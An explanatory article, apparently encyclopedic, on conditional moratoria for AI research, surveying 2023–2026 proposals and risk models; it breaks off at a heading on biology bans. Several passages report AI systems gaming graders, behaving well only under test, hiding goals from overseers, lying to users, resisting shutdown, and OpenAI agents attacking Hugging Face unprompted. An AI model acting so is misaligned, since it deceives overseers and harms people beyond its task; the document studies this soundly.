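# Conditional moratoria on AI research that could yield misaligned successor systems

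## What a conditional moratorium is and what it is meant to prevent

A moratorium is a rule that suspends an activity for a time or until some condition holds. In AI policy, the activity is usually training more capable models or the research that leads up to it. A conditional moratorium starts, or exempts certain work, only under stated conditions. The condition that starts it is the trigger, and the condition that ends it is the release condition. For example, a government might forbid companies to train larger models once existing models can do most of the companies' research unaided, and lift the ban when outside testers can reliably detect a model that hides what it is doing.

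A conditional moratorium is meant to keep anyone from building a misaligned successor system. A successor is an AI system that is more capable than existing ones and built using them. It is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such goals can arise because developers train a model on examples and rewards rather than specifying its goals directly, then infer from its behavior what it has learned. A wrong inference about a present system usually does little harm, but supporters of a moratorium fear that a much more capable system could resist correction, or do great harm before anyone corrected it.

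Most drafters of conditional moratoria want to stop capability research but let safety research continue. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. Safety research makes systems less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing. Much research is both, which is one reason these rules are hard to write.

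In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The adjudicator could be a national authority or a body at or near the laboratory, an arrangement known as local review. A developer could ask the adjudicator for permission by submitting a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe. Ending a moratorium also needs care, because developers can accumulate compute (the chips, data centres and power needed to train and use AI systems) while it lasts. Progress that is stored up in this way and can be released quickly afterwards is called overhang.

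### Bans, pacing and limits on release

Unlike a conditional moratorium, a permanent ban has no release condition. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill in September 2026 that would permanently outlaw superintelligence. Only a new act of Congress could end that ban. The bill also contains a moratorium which, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes), would halt work on systems whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations until a federal safety and review process is running.

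Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable systems without necessarily stopping it. Employees of the leading AI companies used the word in this sense in an open letter of July 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took it up in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. It does not mean halting model training. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the preference for pacing to fatalism in the industry. An indefinite pause looks impractical if somebody will build the technology sooner or later, so the hope is to add "just enough drag" for the guardrails to be ready in time. But a pacing scheme that forbids the next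 training run until evaluators approve it is a conditional moratorium on that run.

A rule on deployment alone limits who may use a finished model. In the United States in 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, and OpenAI had to split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers (Fortune, 2026). Such rules do not cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. For example, a rule on public release would not have covered Anthropic's own use of Mythos. The company unveiled the model in the spring of 2026 and declined to release it publicly, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, but in March it was already polling its research staff on how much more they produced with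 it.

### Three ways to a misaligned successor

Training methods that worked on one system can fail on the next without anyone noticing. Developers reward a model for output that graders approve. While the model is weak, its attempts to cheat are clumsy and graders catch them, so approval tracks good work fairly well. A stronger model may produce wrong answers that pass inspection, or may recognise a test and behave well only during it. In either case the scores stay high, and developers conclude that the method still works. Amodei makes a related point about the models of 2023, which could not seriously deceive or manipulate. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, good test results from a weak model are poor evidence that a more capable successor is aligned.

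Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei's evidence is that a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 without being asked to. He thinks that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast by the head of a rival company. The incident itself is stronger evidence, though it fits this route only in part, because the training had failed but people found out.

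In the second route, an already misaligned model helps build its successor. It might write training code, choose data, design tests or grade answers, and it can pass on a fault through any of these without intending to. For example, a model that gives higher grades to answers resembling its own would teach its successor the same habits. In one essay, Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". It also allows for the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find safety methods that people have missed, or halt development if they find none. Anthropic says this is the part of that future it is least certain about.

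The literature discussed here contains no case of a model passing its misalignment to a successor in this way during ordinary development at a laboratory, but the channels for it exist. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the merged code, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged, and a Claude judge rated the coding sessions from which the company calculates Claude's success rate. All of these copies could miss a fault they share. Still, Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that automated review would have stopped roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

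On the third route, progress becomes too fast for people to check, even if the models doing the research are well behaved. Amodei believes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, chiefly because it helps to build the next generation, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic reports an early sign of this in its own work, where human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

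Amdahl's law, which Anthropic also invokes, illustrates the pressure. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Suppose, with invented figures, that AI does four fifths of the work ten times faster and people do the remaining fifth, all of it checking, at their old speed. The whole job then goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster, because the checking would still take as long as before. A company in a race can exceed that limit by checking less or by handing the checking to models, and handing it to models opens the second route.

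Anyone drafting a rule needs to know which route it is meant to block. The first route can occur whenever anyone trains a stronger system, even if no AI helped, so a rule against it has to apply to training. The second calls for limits on what new models may do inside the laboratory. Almost any delay helps against the third, provided that the people doing the checking use the extra time.

### How much AI research AI now does

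The last two routes depend on automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems largely carry out. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. An "intelligence explosion" would follow if each generation built a better successor faster than the last. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others published a joint paper on that prospect in September 2026. Amodei said at the end of November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might do so in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

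Anthropic has published the most figures. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines rather than their value. In the March poll, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than without AI. Their median estimate was four times as much output, which the company believes was also somewhat high.

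Anthropic's experiments provide more evidence about research itself. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. However, the goal is fixed in advance, and the company warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. In another trial, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric for the agents, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale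 models.

The models lag in judgement. Anthropic asked various models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's in 64 percent of cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

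None of this measures how fast the models improve. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported. That is a large effect, but it is well below what the counts of code suggest, and one estimate at one company cannot establish that the gain will last. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the growth in AI-written code showed a helpful technology and not "a great leap". The magazine also noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing days before it published its warning. On present evidence, AI does most of the coding and a growing part of the experimenting at Anthropic, while people still choose most of what to try. A rule triggered by full automation would not have taken effect yet, though one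 triggered by a marked acceleration might have.

### The proposals, from 2023 to December 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers added that other AI research and products already on the market could continue, and that a limit on the computing used in training could determine which training runs to pause. They conceded that the governance measures they wanted would take longer than six months.

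The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) reports that more than 30,000 people had signed the pause letter by September. The institute pointed to congressional hearings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law as progress since the letter, but the laboratories continued their work. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, and blamed a "race to the bottom". Amodei objects to the pause because in 2023 nobody could say what the extra time was for.

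In October 2025 the institute tried again with the Statement on Superintelligence, which set conditions instead of a date. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text. The AI Safety Newsletter, which counted over 50,000 signatories, called the statement a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not even a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. It is a moratorium by the definition used here, with two conditions for lifting the prohibition, but no one has been appointed to decide when they are met.

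*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026, is more modest. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to change pace now, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, likewise found no call for a stop or a pause in the text. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324, including Pachocki, Amodei and Clark.

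Six weeks later Amodei did call for a change of pace. His September essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as it can be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Amodei thought that if developers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities, they could greatly reduce the risk. Later that month, in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called on governments, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, to make companies limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe.

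More exact proposals followed in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki proposed limits that all developers would agree not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but he did not say where the first limit should be set. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. On the 30th, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

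The same day, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would limit development in two ways. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next ones, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Amodei gave no values for the thresholds. Meanwhile, Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continues during that delay.

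| Proposal | What stops | On what condition | Until when | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None; immediately | At least six months | Mila |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Hardin |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing; a request for tools | None | No period | thezvi |
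| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Nothing outright; capabilities advance more slowly | Evaluators check safety work; companies agree on limits | No date; safety work needs time to keep up | Amodei |
| Sanders bill, September 2026 | Work on systems above 10^25 training operations; superintelligence | Size of training; the bill's definition of superintelligence | A working federal review process; never, for superintelligence | Landes |
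| Pachocki's common limits, November 2026 | Development beyond agreed limits | Perplexity and other measurements reach the limit | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | The Straits Times |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to advance later ones, except for safety work | The model is much more capable | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it | Diario TI |
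| Amodei's capability thresholds, November 2026 | Training or deployment of the model | It passes a threshold without matching gains in safety | Safety catches up | Diario TI |

Pachocki's limits and Amodei's thresholds come closest to a full conditional moratorium, since both have a trigger and a release condition tied to the danger itself, though neither man gives numbers. Amodei nevertheless rejects a general stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. His answer would separate his worry about rivals from his belief that companies can build AI safely.

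Others have attacked the November plan from both sides. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the House version of the Sanders bill, answered that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The AI researcher David Krueger had already argued in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) for a pause on AI itself, which governments would enforce through the chips.

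The sharpest criticism of the waiting period is that it is too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes for argument's sake that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the decisive level of capability. At 14 days each, the waits would add up to twelve weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays were this short because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. These figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but both are well short of the extra year or two that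 Amodei hoped to gain.

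## Deciding whether a moratorium would reduce risk

The case for a moratorium depends on four premises: more capable successor systems may be misaligned, the harm they did could be irreversible, extra time before they arrive would make that harm less likely, and this benefit would outweigh the drawbacks of delay. The argument fails if any premise is false. Even if all four are true, they show only that some moratorium is justified, not which one. People disagree most about the last two premises because both depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

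### Misalignment and irreversible harm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, is among the most pessimistic about alignment. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give its reasons and conclude that developers are not on course to align superintelligence before they build it. Automated training sets up to trillions of numerical weights, which nobody can adjust by hand to give the system a particular goal. Developers have also failed at easier problems. In 2025, users could still trick leading models into producing output that developers had tried to block, and the models cheated on tasks and lied to users despite efforts to stop them.

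Amodei distrusts this kind of forecast. In an essay written before his call for pacing, he wrote that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy stories about AI behaviour turn out wrong. He had in mind the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that a capable AI system is likely to seek power and resist being switched off because both help with almost any goal. Häggström answers in *Full speed ahead!* that nobody denied the complications. If laboratory work has shown Amodei why the dire predictions will fail, Häggström thinks Amodei should explain the reasoning publicly. Amodei's objection counts against near-certainty of doom, but it gives no reason to expect alignment to succeed, and the premise is only that alignment may fail.

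Expert opinion does not settle whether a moratorium would reduce risk, because the experts' estimates of the danger are guesses and cover more than misalignment. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

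Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about restraint in his own name, asks people who find the danger far-fetched what would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraint. In his view, if people accept that some dangerous scenarios are realistic but still oppose restraint, their plan for those scenarios is to die.

The second premise, that the harm could be irreversible, sets misalignment apart from other AI risks. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive even unprecedented catastrophes from mass unemployment, war or engineered diseases. It could not recover from a system capable of permanently disempowering people. Such a system might kill people deliberately to stop them from building competing AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

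The case for a moratorium depends partly on whether people could notice and fix problems in time. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is consistent with the view that they could, since people discovered it and the company responded. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reply that the margin for correction depends on the speed of progress. Claude Mythos was a large jump in AI's ability to attack computer systems, and they cannot rule out that automated research would produce jumps of that size every week or every day. Häggström adds that a misaligned system that understands its own situation may hide both its goals and its abilities, so a lack of incidents would prove little. Nobody has shown that progress will become that fast or that systems will become that good at concealment. The concern that people could not correct problems in time is strongest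 for automated AI research and weakest for a modest advance on a system that people already understand.

### Whether added time lowers the risk

Carlsmith thinks that people discussing restraint often overlook its basic logic. Making each generation of AI safe takes time, and developers who lack that time will fail. This holds even if AI systems do most of the safety research, although they would do it faster than people could.

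How long a moratorium needs to last depends on how people use the time. Carlsmith wants to use it mainly for alignment research by AI systems, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a global ban, doubt that people of present intelligence can solve alignment. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects enhancement to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, so a two-year moratorium might help his plan but would be too short to help theirs.

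A more damaging objection is that safety research may achieve too little, whoever does it. It may also need the strongest models, which would be unavailable under a moratorium. Nobody knows how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026) built a model centered on this unknown quantity in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a laboratory's progress from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in this analysis is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate at any time is roughly the chance that it happens within the next month if it has not happened yet.

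The hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, and it accrues every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It accrues with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. Safety knowledge scales both down in the same proportion:

hazard per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × *e*^(−*S*)

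Here *F* is the capability of the best system, *h* the state hazard per month, *k* the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* the speed at which capability grows, and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. The cumulative hazard *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

Suppose capability research slows down, but the laboratory still takes every step and nobody learns anything about safety. The total step hazard stays the same, but the total state hazard rises because the laboratory spends more months at each level of capability. A slowdown that delays steps without preventing any lowers the risk only if people use the extra time to learn about safety.

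#### A worked example

At full speed, the cumulative hazard in Gan's scenario is 1.386, equivalent to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The laboratory could instead spend twelve months on safety research at its usual rate, without advancing capability, and then continue as it would have without the pause. At the yield Gan assumes, each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After twelve months, 35.6 percent of it remains, so the cumulative hazard falls to 1.386 × 0.356 = 0.493, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 39 percent.

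The same formula gives the results for weaker research, if full speed still carries a 75 percent risk:

| Yield of safety research | Share of later hazard that remains | Chance of catastrophe, without the hazard of the added year | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| Half | 60% | 56% | 57% |
| Zero | 100% | 75% | 76% |

The extra year adds little risk here because the laboratory waits while its system is still weak, when the state hazard is only 0.00235 a month. A shorter wait lowers the chance proportionately less. Three months at the assumed yield would bring it down only to about 66 percent.

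Gan chose the yield to make the year produce a 40 percent risk, so the 39 percent is not evidence that a year of safety work would have this effect. The 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment of the risk if governments capped each company's risk and outside assessors measured it, and the 75 percent is also that group's judgment. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. The example does show that, with the same starting risk and the same year of waiting, the chance of catastrophe can fall by nearly half or not at all, depending on the yield.

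#### When waiting makes things worse

How a rule slows research matters most when safety research is useless. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7 percent of a laboratory's compute, where it would otherwise use half. In that case, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability. Requiring the laboratory to do its research with models that are 21 months old raises the chance by 16.8 points, because most of the added time comes late, when the systems are dangerous.

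A full twelve-month stop at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. Compute keeps growing during the stop, so the laboratory then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result holds only if a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one, which people who worry about overhang would dispute.

Whether a moratorium reduces risk also depends on when it happens. In Gan's 18-month full-speed scenario, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months. A month of delay is worthwhile if the knowledge gained removes more of the risk still ahead than the current system creates during that month. At the usual rate of safety research, this is true until about month 16. After that, delay does more harm than good because the current system is already very dangerous and little development remains.

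Delaying a moratorium until stronger models exist helps noticeably only if those models make safety research more productive and much of the knowledge gained earlier would have gone out of date. Gan tries a case in which the yield of safety research triples over the period and half of any early knowledge is lost. The best time to start a year-long moratorium is then month 9, which lowers the risk by three points more than starting immediately. On these assumptions, a drafter who is unsure of the best moment loses less by acting somewhat early than by acting very late.

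### How long the delay would have to be

Regulators may want to promise both that the risk in any month stays under a cap and that no advance is delayed beyond a set limit, so that a rival does not overtake. Gan works out when both promises can hold. In the scenario, the cap is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The advance would take 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by at most 12, so it must arrive within 30 months.

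Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. *S* has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05, to bring the hazard under the cap. Even with all of its compute on safety research, the laboratory can add at most 0.236 a month to *S*. At least 17.2 months must therefore pass before the final system arrives if it is to meet the cap, regardless of the rule or the order of the work.

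That figure is a minimum for the whole period, not for the added delay. It is a generous minimum, because a laboratory that spends everything on safety never builds the final system. Gan also tests a more ordinary plan, in which the laboratory stops once, at the start, and moves its capability researchers' compute to safety, then returns to its old path and its usual small safety budget. This stop would also have to last 17.2 months to keep the later hazards under the cap. The two figures match by coincidence, but the second is a delay, and it exceeds the 12-month limit.

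The minimum grows if safety research is less productive than assumed. It reaches 30 months at 57 percent of the assumed productivity, and below that no rule can satisfy both promises. At 69 percent or more, Gan finds a policy that satisfies them. The laboratory spends a year only on safety research, while its available compute quadruples. It can then repeat its full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Between 57 and 69 percent, the model does not determine whether any policy can satisfy both promises.

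Under this policy, customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent if productivity is at 69 percent, and 2 percent if it is as assumed. If better evidence made a regulator sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, seven and a half months of safety work at the start would be enough to keep the chance of catastrophe to about 8 percent. Customers would then lose only 4.1 percent of the value of five years' services.

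A monthly cap on the hazard can still allow a high overall chance of catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at the cap for all 30 months, that chance would be 77 percent, slightly more than at full speed. The policies above do much better only because their hazard stays far below the cap most of the time. A drafter who wants to limit the chance of catastrophe should limit the cumulative hazard, as Gan suggests.

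All this assumes that laboratories obey the rule, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that early safety knowledge still protects much stronger systems. The results depend heavily on the last assumption. If early knowledge loses half its value by the time those systems arrive, the policy needs 2.2 times the theoretical minimum productivity, up from 1.2 times. The specific months and percentages should not go into a law. The more durable finding is that nobody can honestly guarantee both a cap on risk and a cap on delay without evidence of how much safety research achieves.

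### Whether the time is worth its cost

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a Brookings commentary on the 2023 open letter, argued that a moratorium would delay AI's benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and climate modelling. It singled out education and access to legal services as areas where delay would do harm. It also questioned whether any US agency had clear legal authority to impose a moratorium, and predicted an immediate court challenge.

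Most proposals for a moratorium would leave existing models in use, so people would lose only what further progress would have added. Fist and Khan also think that limiting the automation of AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move researchers and compute to spreading existing AI through the economy and building specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Whether companies would do so depends on incentives, which Fist and Khan want the government to provide. Their argument is a reasonable answer to Brookings' examples, but it does not address benefits that only a much more capable system could bring.

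#### Bostrom's argument from people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) centres on the benefits that a moratorium would delay. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risk of human extinction, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

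His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that success would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would be 33 percent if success added only 20 years to people's lives.

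Unlike a permanent ban, a temporary moratorium lets people wait for a lower risk and still build the system. Bostrom asks how long it is worth waiting as safety improves. In most of his cases, it is best to launch immediately or wait less than ten years. Waiting reduces the risk very little when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast, so the longest waits are worthwhile when its speed is in between. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young lose less by waiting.

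Bostrom expects the fastest progress on safety just after developers have a system with general human-level abilities, when researchers can test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then delay deployment for some months or a few years. On this view, a bar on deployment does more good than a halt to research. He also models safety tests that a risky system tends to fail. With such tests, the best policy is to launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are not. This favors release conditions over a moratorium of fixed length, but only if the people in charge act on the results.

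Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, which leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. He also disputes Bostrom's assumption that people want above all to live longer and better lives. He doubts that many would accept a 95 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, or even a 1 percent chance, for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does not mention consent, and Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble unless a solid majority of the world's people agree to it.

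Bostrom concedes in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a full judgment would have to include other important factors. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered. He offers it as one component of a wider view. The paper's argument is a good one against delaying for generations but, by his own figures, a poor one against delaying for a few years.

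#### How much safety a year has to buy

Carlsmith compares the yearly risks of waiting for superintelligence with how much waiting would reduce the risk from misalignment. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1 percent a year. On the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would remove both these deaths and this risk, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

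Bostrom uses a higher death rate, 2.5 percent a year, because he spreads deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. Carlsmith suspects this is too high, and for a short delay he seems to be right. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.78 percent of the world's population. Most people alive are young enough to live through a delay of two or three years.

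Carlsmith's comparison makes Gan's formula useful even to people who do not accept the 75 percent figure. Suppose the risk at full speed is only 5 percent. At the assumed yield, a year of safety work lowers it to about 2 percent, a gain of 3 percentage points, which is well above the 0.75 percent of people who die in the meantime. At a tenth of the yield, the gain is only 0.4 points, so the delay does people alive today more harm than good. It is still worthwhile for someone who cares mainly about civilisation's survival, for whom the threshold is 0.1 points. When the starting risk is this low, its size does not settle whether to delay, and the answer can depend on both the yield and the weight given to future people.

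Scher and colleagues hold that a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that governments strictly regulate nuclear power over risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They would accept a halt lasting decades. Carlsmith shares much of their fear but objects to such fixed standards. If a moratorium can end only when someone has a formal proof of safety, or when nearly everyone agrees, other dangers keep accumulating after the easy gains in safety are over. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Comparing how fast a moratorium reduces AI risk with how fast other dangers accumulate is the better guide to when it should stop. But a 10 percent risk is ample reason to begin one if a year of work can reduce it by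 even a percentage point or two.

### Harm that a moratorium could do

The only downside considered so far is delay. Carlsmith believes that in an ideal world, where everyone complied with a moratorium and it started and stopped sensibly, people would hold back superintelligence for several years, but he has doubts about a moratorium in the real world.

Carlsmith worries most about concentration of power. A domestic regulator need not cause it. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or refuse projects that belong to competing companies. There is no such neutral authority between countries. Governments might merge AI development into a single project or let one dominant state use force to impose the limits, and either could give a small group enormous power. Carlsmith also fears that democracies could lose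 ground to authoritarian rivals. He thinks an international limit could hold for a few years and doubts it could hold for decades, but he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research.

Bostrom lists other ways a moratorium could do harm. One that comes too early may look pointless and lead people to refuse a later one that would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can examine it. A badly written rule may add paperwork for companies without reducing the danger. A temporary halt may become permanent without anyone formally deciding that it should. Each of these harms follows from an ordinary failure of law-making, so supporters cannot dismiss them as remote possibilities. But Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is, and careful drafting could prevent several.

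A conditional moratorium avoids some of the drawbacks of halting research because it stops nothing until its trigger is met. Carlsmith finds the case especially strong for this kind of preparation, which he calls building the brakes. People set up the means to slow down before they know whether they will have to, and use them if the evidence of danger grows. He accepts that the evidence could instead point to less danger, and that restraint might become the worse choice even while a real risk of misalignment remained.

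Fist and Khan want the US government to prepare now. If automated AI research turns out to be as dangerous as its developers fear, they argue, the public will demand action, and politicians without a plan may rush through a crude law. They give the example of a recent proposal to ban AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also stop new compute from going to medicine, science or anything else.

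## How research bans in biology worked and how AI differs

The open letter of March 2023 appealed to precedent, saying that society had already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects. A note listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics. Biologists have several times stopped work for fear of a disaster that had not yet happened. Five such halts since 1974 had quite different outcomes from one another.

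### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

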